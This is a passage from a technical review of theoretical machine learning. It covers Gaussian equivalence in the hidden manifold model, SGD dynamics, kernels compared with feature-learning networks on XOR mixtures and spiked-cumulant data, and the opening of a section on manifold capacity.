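remains of order one for every latent coordinate $r$, and that the same holds for sums containing products of several weights and several entries of $F$. If the weights are unrelated to $F$, the terms have random signs and their sum is about $\sqrt d$, so the condition holds. If $w_k$ equals a column of $F$, the expression is about $\sqrt d$, or 100 for $d=10{,}000$.

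The matrix $F$ can be random, deterministic or learned from data. The original derivation computes moments up to the fourth and leaves the general case to a later proof. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for generators with one layer. Its theorem bounds the distance between the true distribution of the sums and the Gaussian one, in terms of matrices computable from $F$ and the weights. The theorem requires the folding function to be smooth or at least to have bounded slope. It does not cover the sign function, which jumps at zero, although simulations with that function agree well with the theory.

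### From 20,000 weights to a few averages

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues used the equivalence to predict the whole course of training. One-pass SGD trains both layers of their network, $f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^N v_k\,\sigma(h_k)$, on the squared error. The test error at any moment depends only on the output weights and on three sets of covariances, which physicists call order parameters:

$$Q_{kl}=\mathbb{E}[h_kh_l],\qquad R_{kj}=\mathbb{E}[h_kh^*_j],\qquad T_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[h^*_ih^*_j].$$

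The covariances $R_{kj}$ show how closely each hidden neuron follows each target neuron.

For some choices of $\sigma$ the error has an explicit formula. Suppose the network and the target each have one neuron with $\sigma(h)=\operatorname{erf}(h/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped function between $-1$ and 1, and that $T$ and both output weights equal one. Half the mean squared error is then

$$\frac1\pi\left[\arcsin\frac{Q}{1+Q}+\frac{\pi}{6}-2\arcsin\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)}}\right].$$

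It equals $1/6$ when the hidden weights are zero and would vanish if $Q=R=1$.

To predict training, one also needs to know how these covariances change. A new example changes the first-layer weights by

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,v_k\,\Delta\,\sigma'(h_k)\,x,\qquad \Delta=f(x)-y.$$

Since $R_{kj}$ is linear in $w_k$, each step changes it in proportion to $\Delta\,\sigma'(h_k)$ times another weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The current weights do not depend on the new example, so the equivalence also applies to this sum, and the average change is an average over a few Gaussian variables. Each step changes $R_{kj}$ by only about $1/d$. Over $d$ steps the random fluctuations largely cancel, and $R_{kj}$ follows a smooth curve as a function of $t=n/d$.

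With isotropic inputs, the average changes depend only on $Q$, $R$, $T$ and the output weights, so the equations are closed. In the hidden manifold model, the input coordinates are correlated, and the extra weighted sum has covariances that are not among the order parameters. Equations for those covariances would contain further unknown covariances, and so on. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues avoid this by splitting the weights along the eigenvectors of $F^{\mathsf T}F/d$. Along a single eigenvector, the correlations act as multiplication by a number, so each eigenvalue has its own closed equation, and $R_{kj}$ is an average over the eigenvalues.

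The equations simplify when $m/d$ is small. If $F$ has independent Gaussian entries and $m/d=0.01$, all the eigenvalues lie between 0.81 and 1.21, and they contribute nearly equally to $R_{kj}$ at the end of training. Seven ordinary differential equations are then enough for a network with as many neurons as the target.

The main test of the theory used $d = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$, and two neurons each in the network and the target, which gave the network 20,002 weights. A single run of SGD closely followed the predicted curves for the error, the covariances and the output weights, even though the theory describes infinitely large systems. The predictions were also accurate when $F$ was a Hadamard matrix, a deterministic matrix of $+1$s and $-1$s with orthogonal columns.

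### Specialization of the hidden neurons

In this run, the error first fell while both hidden neurons remained about equally correlated with both target neurons. At around $t=10$, or 100,000 examples, each hidden neuron began to correlate more with one target neuron and less with the other. Before this specialization, a network with several neurons predicts no better than a network with one. In the equations, the early stage corresponds to a saddle point, where the error hardly changes until small differences between the neurons have grown.

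The information leap helps to explain the delay. Let $p = h^*_1 + h^*_2$ and $q = h^*_1 - h^*_2$. The target is linearly correlated with $p$, so the neurons find this direction easily. But both target neurons have the same output weight, so exchanging them changes the sign of $q$ without changing the output. The output therefore has no linear correlation with $q$, even once $p$ is known, and the network has to use a degree-2 correlation, which makes the information leap 2.

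If the network has more neurons than the target, several of them specialize on the same target neuron. These extra neurons can lower the final error considerably with isotropic inputs, but they helped only a little on hidden manifold data. The learning rate also had little effect on the final error. Both findings would make sense if most of the remaining error comes from imperfect information about the latent coordinates, which neither extra neurons nor a smaller learning rate would provide.

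### How the latent dimension affects the error

To predict well, a hidden neuron has to reproduce some $h^*_j$ from the inputs. By Gaussian equivalence, the $d$ input coordinates act as noisy measurements of $m$ unknown numbers, so the noise matters less when there are many measurements per unknown. With sign inputs and a small ratio $m/d$, the best weighted sum of the coordinates misses a fraction of about

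$$\frac{c-b^2}{b^2}\cdot\frac md\approx0.57\,\frac md$$

of the variance of $h^*_j$.

The table gives the lowest errors that the equivalence allows for a target with two orthogonal erf neurons of equal weight, assuming sign inputs, a Gaussian feature matrix and unlimited data. SGD with a fixed learning rate may not quite reach these errors.

| $m/d$ | Variance of $h^*_j$ missed | Target variance unexplained by the best two-neuron network | Target variance unexplained by the best linear predictor |
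|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 32% | 34% |

At $m/d=0.01$, the network's error can be one eighth of a linear predictor's. At $m/d=0.5$, the two errors are almost equal, because poor information about the latent coordinates limits both predictors. The lower ratio is probably more realistic, since estimates for common image datasets are between 0.01 and 0.02.

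Goldt, Mézard and colleagues also found that the error of trained networks rises with $m/d$. They measured the error for $m=25$, 50, 100 and 200, choosing $d$ to set the ratio. The results approached the theoretical curve as $m$ grew. At small ratios the results differed from the curve, mainly because correlations in the inputs make two orthogonal target neurons overlap slightly when $m$ is finite. Including an overlap of $1/m$ in the theory brought it much closer to the measurements.

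### What fixed features can learn

The original paper analyses only networks that train both layers. It does not prove that kernels do worse on this data.

Gerace and colleagues studied fixed features on the same kind of data. They fitted a linear predictor $\langle w,x\rangle$ with a ridge penalty and various losses, in the limit where $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow in proportion. If $x$ is regarded as the data, the method is linear regression or classification on hidden manifold inputs. One can also regard the latent vector $z$ as isotropic data in $m$ dimensions and the $x_i$ as $d$ random features of it.

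In both interpretations, Gaussian equivalence restricts what the predictor can learn. For a folding function with $a=0$,

$$\langle w,x\rangle\approx\frac{b}{\sqrt m}\langle F^{\mathsf T}w,z\rangle+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent of $z$. Whatever the weights, the predictor is a linear function of the latent coordinates plus noise. For the target $(h^*)^2-1$, which has no linear part, nothing beats a constant prediction. This agrees with the monomial count, because $n$ is proportional to $m$ and there are about $m^2/2$ quadratic monomials.

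A kernel method applied to $x$ adds another fixed feature map after the folding function. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues treat this map as one more layer of the generator and conjecture that the equivalence still holds. If so, when $n$, $d$ and $m$ are proportional, a kernel also learns only the part of the target that is linear in the latent coordinates. A network with trained hidden neurons can learn nonlinear functions of the few sums $h_k$, and specialization makes these sums follow the right latent directions. For the two-neuron target, the network's advantage is limited because the linear part accounts for 95.5% of the variance.

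Gerace and colleagues mostly used the sign of one linear function of $z$ as the target, for which a linear predictor is sufficient. With sign features, $n=3m$ and the best ridge penalty for each loss, the classification error levelled off at 17% for the squared loss and 16% for the logistic loss as the number of features grew. With $m/d=0.1$, an erf folding function and unlimited data, the error was 3.25%. The noise calculation gives the same figure. The predictor misses about 1% of the variance of the hidden variable, so its correlation with that variable is 0.995, and two Gaussian variables with this correlation have opposite signs 3.25% of the time.

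For small $m/d$, the linear predictor had low error even with fewer examples than input coordinates, if $n$ was at least roughly $m$. It doesn't need feature learning, because the latent directions carry most of the variance of the inputs. Gerace and colleagues left open whether hidden neurons would improve the predictions.

Their formula comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues report that Dhifallah and Lu later proved the formula for single-layer generators.

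### Kernels at realistic sizes

The restriction to linear functions holds in the limit where $m$ and $n$ grow together, but it can be misleading for $m=100$ and $d=10{,}000$. At these sizes, the inputs resemble spiked covariates. By Gaussian equivalence, sign inputs have a variance of about 64 in each of the 100 latent directions and 0.36 in all others. The total variance is 10,000, so the kernel's effective dimension is about 156 instead of 10,000.

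If the theory of spiked covariates applies, a kernel needs roughly $156^3/3!\approx640{,}000$ examples to learn the cubic part of the target. The linear and cubic parts account for 99.5% of the variance of the two-neuron target. In the experiment, the hidden neurons began to specialize after about 100,000 examples. A kernel might therefore match the network with only several times as much data. This rough estimate ignores constants, and neither paper tested it.

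The gap is much larger in a bigger system with the same ratio. For $m=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, specialization at $t=10$ would take 10 million examples, while the kernel would need about 640 billion for the cubic part. The hidden manifold model can therefore give networks a large advantage, but mainly when the number of latent coordinates is large.

### Where the equivalence fails

The reduction to Gaussian variables fails most simply when a neuron has only one nonzero weight. If the input coordinates are signs, the neuron's weighted input takes only two values, so it is not Gaussian. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no single weight is too large.

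The equivalence also requires many latent coordinates. With $m=1$ and the sign function, every $x_i$ is either $\operatorname{sign}(z)$ or its negative, so the dataset consists of two points. Each sum $h_k$ then takes only two values, however large $d$ is.

A less obvious failure arises when the weights align with products of entries of $F$. Suppose $F$ has independent Gaussian entries and a neuron has weights $w_i=F_{i1}F_{i2}$. Apart from a random remainder, its input then contains the term

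$$\mu_2\,\frac{\sqrt d}{m}\,z_1z_2,\qquad \mu_2=\mathbb{E}[\psi(u)(u^2-1)].$$

The product $z_1z_2$ is not Gaussian. If $m/d$ stays fixed, the coefficient shrinks to zero as the system grows, so this alignment is harmless in the limit, but the coefficient does not shrink if $d$ grows like $m^2$. For a ReLU folding function, $\mu_2\approx0.4$, so the coefficient is 0.4 for $m=100$ and $d=10{,}000$. The term vanishes for the sign function, and for every other odd function, because $\mu_2=0$. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues likewise find that the equivalence requires stricter conditions when $\mu_2$ is nonzero.

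Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, show that training can produce this kind of failure. They fit random features of isotropic data when the number of features and the number of examples both grow like the square of the input dimension ($d, n \propto m^2$ in the notation of the hidden manifold model). At this scale, a model with fixed features can learn quadratic functions. If the target is $(h^*)^2-1$, the fitted predictor contains a multiple of the target, which has the skewed distribution of a squared Gaussian.

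They compared this single-index target with a random polynomial that has equally large parts of each degree but no preferred direction. A Gaussian model gives identical predictions for the two. In simulations with 50 input dimensions and 1,250 examples, these predictions were correct for the random polynomial under every combination of training and test losses they tried. For the single-index target, the predictions were correct when training and testing both used the squared error, but failed when training used the hinge loss or testing measured the fraction of misclassified inputs.

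Wen and colleagues correct the Gaussian model by keeping the exact distribution along the few directions that the target depends on. They add a small number of non-Gaussian features that depend on these directions and treat everything else as Gaussian. They prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses.

Even where Gaussian equivalence holds, it limits what the model can explain. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, acknowledges that the model is equivalent to a type of Gaussian input. The curvature of the manifold affects a small network only by adding noise, so the model cannot explain how networks exploit curved structure or separate classes with the same means and covariances. The noise term also hides information that the inputs contain. With sign inputs, each coordinate gives the side of a plane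 on which the latent vector lies, and 10,000 planes in 100 dimensions can determine its direction more precisely than the best weighted sum. A method that used this information could have lower error than the values in the table.

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that Gaussian equivalence also holds for many generators with several layers, which might produce richer data. They numerically estimated the covariances for deep image generators trained on real photographs and put them into the same equations. The predictions matched simulations with inputs from those generators.

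### Generative models on hidden manifold data

Researchers also use the model outside supervised learning. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (Agliari, Barra and colleagues, 2026) tests an associative memory on patterns taken from it. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (George and Macris, 2026) uses the hidden manifold model to study how many examples diffusion models need. Such a model generates new data by starting from noise and removing it gradually. To do this, it has to learn the score, a function that gives the direction in which a noisy input becomes more probable. George and Macris represent the score with random features.

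When the folding function is linear, the manifold is flat and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows about linearly with $m$. Slight curvature removes much of the benefit of a small $m$. In one example, adding a quadratic term that contributes 5% of the variance of each input coordinate moves the learning curves for different $m$ closer together.

The quadratic term is small, but its equivalent noise can be much larger than the diffusion noise, which suggests why the term matters. At the lowest noise level that George and Macris plot, near the end of generation, the diffusion noise has a variance of 0.002 per coordinate. The quadratic term behaves like additional noise of variance 0.05 in all $d$ directions, 25 times as much. At this scale, the data effectively fills the ambient space as far as the random features are concerned. George and Macris leave open whether a network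 that also trained its first layer could adapt to the curved manifold.

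## Classes told apart by hidden directions: XOR clusters and spiked cumulants

In the hidden manifold model, the latent coordinates determine the output. In many classification problems, the class instead determines the distribution of the inputs, and the task is to tell which distribution an input came from. In two models of such problems, the classes differ along only one or two of the $d$ directions. The classes in the XOR mixture have the same mean but different covariances. In the spiked cumulant model, they have the same mean and covariance, and differ only in averages of products of four or more coordinates. Neural networks need fewer examples than kernels in both models, but the hidden direction is much harder to find in the spiked cumulant model.

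### Four clouds in an XOR pattern

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the logical function that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If the four combinations of true and false are the corners of a square, XOR is true on one diagonal and false on the other, so no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) extends this pattern to high dimensions. Inputs come with equal probability from four Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction. The clouds of class $+1$ have centres $u_1$ and $-u_1$, and those of class $-1$ have centres $u_2$ and $-u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The other $d-2$ directions contain only noise.

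Most of an input is noise. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\tau^2=0.1$, the noise has length about 10, while the centres are at distance 1 from the origin. Two inputs are typically 14.14 apart if they come from the same cloud and 14.21 apart if they come from different classes, so one can learn very little about the class from distances between inputs.

An oracle that knows the centres would assign each input to the class of the nearest one. This amounts to checking whether $|\langle u_1,x\rangle|$ is larger than $|\langle u_2,x\rangle|$. The boundary consists of two perpendicular lines in the plane of the centres, and the oracle is wrong when noise carries an input across exactly one of them. Its error is

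$$\frac12\left[1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where erf is the S-shaped error function. The error is 2.5% for $\tau^2=0.1$ and 36% for $\tau=1$. No classifier can do better, because the clouds overlap.

### Four neurons are enough

A network with four ReLU neurons can reproduce the oracle's rule exactly if its weight vectors point to the four centres:

$$\sigma(\langle u_1,x\rangle)+\sigma(-\langle u_1,x\rangle)-\sigma(\langle u_2,x\rangle)-\sigma(-\langle u_2,x\rangle)=|\langle u_1,x\rangle|-|\langle u_2,x\rangle|.$$

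Refinetti and colleagues trained both layers by one-pass SGD on the squared error to see whether training finds such weights. They predicted the result with order-parameter equations like those for the hidden manifold model. With $n$ proportional to $d$, the final error of a four-neuron network was close to the oracle's at every noise level.

The agreement is imperfect because the weights that minimize the squared error differ slightly from those that minimize the number of mistakes. In a simulation with eight neurons, the weight vectors first turned toward the centres and later moved slightly away. Some runs also got stuck. In sets of 20 simulations with $d=800$, extra neurons made a run more likely to reach the best solution, but they did not lower the error of the runs that reached it.

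The equations describe training only once the neurons have a small but fixed overlap with the centres. At random initialization, the overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$. Because the classes first differ in their second moments, the earlier result for an information exponent of 2 suggests that the initial search adds a factor of $\log d$.

### Why random features act almost linearly

Moving from one cloud to another shifts a random feature's input $\langle w,x\rangle$, where $w$ is a random unit vector, by only about $1/\sqrt d$, which is far smaller than the noise $\tau$. Over so short a distance the average response of the feature changes almost linearly, so the average output of any predictor built on these features is also nearly a linear function of the cloud's centre, plus a constant. If $g(c)$ is the average output for the cloud centred at $c$, then

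$$g(u_1)+g(-u_1)\approx g(u_2)+g(-u_2).$$

The outputs therefore cannot be clearly positive for both clouds of one class and clearly negative for both clouds of the other. In effect, the features map one XOR pattern to another, which a linear predictor cannot separate.

The responses do have a small quadratic part, and a rough calculation shows how many features it takes to use it. In a single feature, the quadratic part is about $1/(d\tau^2)$ times as large as the random variation of the response. Over $N$ features, the quadratic parts add up to $N/(d\tau^2)$ and the random variations to about $\sqrt N$. The two are equal when

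$$N\approx d^2\tau^4.$$

Refinetti and colleagues found the same scaling. With unlimited data, their error curves for different $d$, $N$ and $\tau$ coincided when plotted against $\tau\sqrt d/N^{1/4}$. Citing earlier work, they assume the error depends on the smaller of $N$ and $n$, so a kernel, which corresponds to unlimited features, needs about $d^2\tau^4$ examples. For a fixed noise level this is of order $d^2$, and with $n$ of order $d$ a kernel does no better than chance as $d$ grows.

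The spiked covariates model gives the same estimate. The inputs have variance $\tau^2+\frac12$ along $u_1$ and $u_2$ and $\tau^2$ in all other directions, so for small $\tau$ the effective dimension is about $2d\tau^2$. The oracle's rule is equivalent to taking the sign of the quadratic function $\langle u_1,x\rangle^2-\langle u_2,x\rangle^2$, and the number of samples a kernel needs to learn it is about the square of the effective dimension.

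With $d=10{,}000$ and $2d$ features, random features start to do better than chance when $1/\tau$ is roughly 8, ignoring constants. At that noise level, the oracle misclassifies about three inputs in a billion.

The network's advantage in the number of examples is less clear at moderate dimensions. In the simulation with eight neurons and $d=1{,}000$, the neurons were best aligned with the centres after about 300,000 examples, although the classification error may have levelled off earlier. By the same scaling, a kernel with 300,000 examples should do better than chance for any $\tau$ below about 0.7. The theory shows that the number of examples required grows at different rates for the network and the kernel, but not that this network needed fewer examples than a kernel at $d=1{,}000$.

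The outcome also depends on how far apart the centres are. If the distances between them grow like $\sqrt d$, both random features and networks classify almost perfectly in high dimension. Refinetti and colleagues stretched the square of centres into a long rectangle, with only one side growing with $d$. Random features then beat chance, but their error stayed the same as $d$ grew and was higher than the network's.

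### The difference in covariances

The XOR classes have covariance matrices $\tau^2I+u_1u_1^{\mathsf T}$ and $\tau^2I+u_2u_2^{\mathsf T}$. Estimating both from labelled data and subtracting them gives $u_1u_1^{\mathsf T}-u_2u_2^{\mathsf T}$ plus sampling noise of order $\tau^2\sqrt{d/n}$. Once $n$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $d$, the leading eigenvectors of this difference reveal $u_1$ and $u_2$, which reduces classification to a two-dimensional problem. A simple method without a neural network can therefore also learn from about $d$ examples, although a kernel applied to the raw inputs cannot.

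*Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) studies two Gaussian classes with equal means and different covariances. The best classifier is again the sign of a quadratic function. Linear networks of any depth cannot match it, but trained networks with quadratic neurons came close.

### Proofs for XOR with and without a margin

Refinetti and colleagues derived their results with methods from statistical physics, without attempting rigorous proofs. Other researchers have proved a similar separation for binary inputs, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and the class depends on the product $x_1x_2$. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024), lazy training requires about $d^2$ examples for this problem, while several analyses show that about $d$ suffice for feature learning. The paper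 itself proves that a network with a constant number of quadratic neurons can learn the problem in about $\log d$ large steps.

Binary inputs leave a margin, since every input is at distance 1 from the boundary between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, remove this margin by using isotropic Gaussian inputs with the label $-\operatorname{sgn}(x_1x_2)$. The inputs then don't form separate clouds, and about 15% of them lie within 0.1 of the boundary. This is a multi-index model with two hidden directions. Because the label has no linear part, a rotation-invariant kernel needs about $d^2$ examples.

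They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained with plain SGD learns this rule from about $d$ examples, up to a power of $\log d$. SGD trains both layers at the same time, so the objection that many proofs train the layers separately does not apply for this target.

As in the stripe model, the neurons evolve almost independently while the network's output is small. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards the two directions $\pm(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and those with negative output weights turn towards $\pm(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The neurons form four blocks, one for each quadrant. Individual neurons are hard to follow once they interact because they grow at different rates. The proof therefore tracks the total size of each block and shows that the four sizes remain nearly equal.

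The bound on the average loss is of order $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, so it falls only from 0.72 to 0.62 times an unspecified constant as $d$ grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Inputs near the boundary cause this slow rate. For any fixed distance $\varepsilon$, the probability that the network correctly classifies an input further than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary tends to one as $d$ grows, so the fraction of mistakes also tends to zero.

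### Cumulants

The difference in covariances makes the XOR directions relatively easy to find. To study what happens without such a difference, one needs a measure of structure beyond the covariance. Cumulants are the coefficients in an expansion of the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\langle\xi,x\rangle}]$ in powers of $\xi$. For a single variable with mean zero,

$$\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\xi x}]=\frac{\kappa_2}{2}\xi^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\xi^3+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\xi^4+\cdots,\qquad \kappa_4=\mathbb{E}[x^4]-3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2.$$

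The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is $\mathbb{E}[x^3]$ when the mean is zero. For a Gaussian variable, all cumulants after the second are zero, so a nonzero value indicates non-Gaussian structure. A variable that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, but its fourth cumulant is $\kappa_4=1-3=-2$. For a vector, the second cumulants are the covariances, and higher-order cumulants describe dependence among three or more coordinates that the covariances do not capture.

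Higher-order cumulants appear to matter for real images. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which removing them from the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. The experiment does not show whether they also explain the advantage of neural networks over kernel methods.

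### The spiked cumulant model

Székely and colleagues use a classification problem in which only higher-order cumulants distinguish the classes. Inputs of the first class are isotropic Gaussian vectors. Inputs of the second class have the same distribution except along one hidden unit vector $u$, the spike, where

$$\langle u,x\rangle=\frac{\sqrt\beta\,g+\zeta}{\sqrt{1+\beta}}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian variable, $g$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\beta$ sets the signal strength. The theorems also allow other symmetric distributions for $g$.

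Dividing by $\sqrt{1+\beta}$, a step called whitening, brings the variance along $u$ from $1+\beta$ back to one. Both classes then have mean zero and identity covariance, so no method that uses only means and covariances can distinguish them, however many examples it has. Without whitening, principal component analysis could find $u$.

For $\beta=10$, the distribution of $\langle u,x\rangle$ in the second class has two humps at about $\pm0.95$, each with standard deviation 0.30, and a fourth cumulant of about $-1.65$. Someone who knew $u$ could classify about 71% of inputs correctly.

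Székely and colleagues compare this with the spiked Wishart model, in which $g$ is Gaussian and there is no whitening, so the second class has a larger variance along $u$. With $\beta=5$, knowing $u$ would give an accuracy of about 70%. The two tasks are therefore about equally hard once $u$ is known, and they differ mainly in how many examples it takes to find $u$.

### Statistical and computational limits

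The theory concerns a related problem. Given $n$ inputs that all come from the same class, the task is to decide which class it is, with a probability of error that tends to zero. Székely and colleagues prove that this is impossible, even with unlimited computation, if $n$ grows like $d^\alpha$ with $\alpha < 1$. In their model, every coordinate of $u$ is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, so there are $2^d$ possible directions. Each example contains limited information, so singling out one direction takes about $d$ examples.

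Their proof shows that a necessary condition holds above about $d$ examples, but not that this many are enough. For small $d$, an exhaustive search over all directions began to succeed near $n=d$. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) cites a proof that, with unlimited computation, about $d$ examples are necessary and sufficient to estimate non-Gaussian directions.

Exhaustive search takes exponential time, and faster methods seem to need about $d^2$ examples. For example, a simple spectral method replaces each input by its $d^2$ pairwise products $x_ix_j$ and estimates their covariance matrix. The fourth cumulant adds a contribution of fixed size to this matrix along a single direction, whose entries are the products $u_iu_j$. With $d^2$ variables instead of $d$, the sampling noise is about $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, so the signal exceeds the noise only when $n$ is larger than about $d^2$.

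To show that a large class of methods needs this many, Székely and colleagues analyse tests based on polynomials of the whole dataset, with degree slightly above $\log n$. They prove that these polynomials cannot reliably distinguish the two distributions if $n$ grows more slowly than $d^2$, and that above this threshold polynomials of degree four in each input can. Earlier lower bounds for algorithms that learn from averages over the data give the same threshold.

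Extending the limit to every polynomial-time algorithm requires the low-degree conjecture, which holds that if such polynomials fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem with some added noise, then every polynomial-time algorithm fails. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) first disproved a version for longer running times, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the standard one. Mao constructs random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from uniformly random ones, but that an algorithm can distinguish quickly by computing the rank of a matrix, even with a small amount of noise. A version of the example also works for Gaussian data.

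These counterexamples rely on special algebraic structure that the spiked cumulant model does not obviously have, and Buhai and colleagues still accept the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence that a problem is hard. They also note that lattice-based algorithms can beat low-degree predictions on noiseless data but fail with slight noise. In the spiked cumulant model, $\zeta$ provides such noise. The $d^2$ limit is therefore proven for certain classes of algorithms, and plausible but unproved for all fast algorithms.

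### Networks and random features in simulation

Székely and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with $5d$ neurons by SGD for up to 200 passes over the data, and compared them with ridge regression on $5d$ random features. The table shows how many examples each approach needs to tell the classes apart. Its single-neuron results come from *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024).

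| Approach | Spike in the variance | Spike in the fourth cumulant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials | $d$ | $d^2$ | Proof |
| One neuron, one-pass SGD | $d$, up to logarithms | $d^3$, up to logarithms | Proof |
| Two-layer network, many passes | $d$ | $d^2$ | Simulation |
| $5d$ random features | $d^2$ | Still at chance with $d^2$ | Simulation |

For the spike in the variance, a replica calculation also predicts that random features stay at chance when $n$ is proportional to $d$.

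With $5d$ neurons, some start with a fairly large overlap with the spike. For $d=100$, the largest is typically about 0.3. To check whether this mattered, Székely and colleagues repeated the experiments with every initial overlap set to $1/\sqrt d$ and got qualitatively the same results.

Random features fail on the cumulant task because the two classes have the same averages for all polynomials up to degree 3. A kernel that has learned only the parts of the target up to degree 3 does no better than chance. There are about $d^4/4!$ monomials of degree 4, so a kernel would need about that many examples to fit the fourth-degree part. For $d=100$ this is about 4.2 million, compared with $d^2=10{,}000$.

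The simulations do not test this prediction directly, because they use only $5d$ random features, which are too few to fit a fourth-degree function whatever the number of examples. The failure at $d^2$ examples is consistent with kernel theory, but it would probably have occurred with more data too.

The same limitation affects a second experiment, on a simple model of 20-pixel images with sharp edges. The task was to distinguish these images from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. The images have non-Gaussian structure in many directions, unlike the inputs in the spiked cumulant model. Székely and colleagues varied the output scale of a network with 100 neurons to move it gradually from feature learning to lazy training. The lazier the network, the more data it needed, and the laziest failed even with 20,000 examples. But the network had only about 2,100 weights, whereas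 there are 8,855 monomials of degree 4 in 20 variables, so a kernel with unlimited features might have done better.

Methods other than neural networks can also find non-Gaussian directions. Independent component analysis looks for projections of the data that are as far from Gaussian as possible. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, FastICA, a standard algorithm for this, recovered a non-Gaussian direction from patches of ImageNet photographs with about $d^2$ examples, but not with about $d$.

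### Proofs for a single neuron, and help from the covariance

In the simulations, an ordinary two-layer network succeeds with $d^2$ examples, but no theorem yet guarantees this. Bardone and Goldt prove that a single neuron trained by one-pass SGD with small steps cannot find the cumulant spike with far fewer than $d^3$ examples. This agrees with the isotropic theory, where an information exponent of 4 means that $d^{4-1}=d^3$ examples are needed. Smoothing the loss would reduce this to $d^{4/2}=d^2$. Making many passes over the data may have a similar effect, but Bardone and Goldt leave this open. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same $d^3$ threshold for a diffusion model trained by a similar form of SGD.

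Networks learn from higher-order cumulants quickly on photographs, which is surprising given how hard these cumulants are to learn from. In simulations with separate spikes in the mean, the covariance and the higher-order cumulants, Bardone and Goldt found that networks learned the spikes one after another, with long plateaus in between. But on CIFAR-10, the test loss fell smoothly, without plateaus.

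One proposal is that the variables along different directions in real data are correlated. Suppose a Gaussian variable $\lambda$ gives the second class a larger variance along $u$, and a variable $\nu=\pm1$ gives it a non-Gaussian distribution along a perpendicular direction $v$. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, finding $v$ still takes about $d^3$ examples. If they are positively correlated, for example because $\nu$ is the sign of $\lambda$, about $d\log^2d$ examples are enough to find both directions. The correlation adds to the loss a term proportional to the product of the neuron's overlaps with $u$ and $v$, so a growing overlap with $u$ also increases the overlap with $v$. For a single neuron, the proof requires the two initial overlaps to have the same sign, which happens half the time.

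In simulations with $d=128$, the network began using the non-Gaussian structure after about 10,000 steps with the correlation, compared with over a million without it. But the correlation also gives the leading eigenvector of the second class's covariance matrix an overlap of about 0.29 with $v$, for the values used in the simulation, so principal component analysis could partly find $v$ too.

To see whether the network was learning only from this covariance, Bardone and Goldt tested it on Gaussian inputs with the same means and covariances as the original classes. At first, its error was the same on both kinds of data. After about 10,000 steps the two errors diverged, which shows that the network had begun to use the higher-order cumulants as well. The covariance apparently gives some neurons an initial overlap with $v$, which lets them learn the non-Gaussian structure much sooner than they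 would from a random start.

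## Object manifolds: measuring how well a representation separates classes

On artificial data, researchers can check whether a network has found the hidden directions because they chose those directions themselves. Nobody knows the right directions for photographs, so researchers can instead measure how well the responses of a network's neurons separate one object from another.

A layer with $N$ neurons represents an image as the list of the neurons' responses, which is a point in $N$-dimensional space. An object manifold is the set of responses to all views of one object, such as a dog in different poses, positions and lighting. The term is looser than "smooth manifold" because it also covers finite sets of points, such as the responses to 1,000 photographs of giant pandas. The hidden manifold model is a different construction, which generates all inputs from one set of latent coordinates.

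Manifold capacity measures separability. Each object gets a label of $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and all views of the object share that label. A linear classifier must then place every view on the correct side of a hyperplane. The capacity is the largest number of objects per neuron for which such a hyperplane almost always exists.

### Two random points per neuron

In the simplest case, each object is a single point. Cover proved in 1965 that if $P$ points are in general position (no $N$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent), the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate equals the probability of getting fewer than $N$ heads in $P-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With $N=100$, this fraction is 99.998% for 150 points, exactly 50% for 200 and less than 0.1% for 250. The capacity is therefore two points per neuron, and the transition becomes sharper as $N$ grows.

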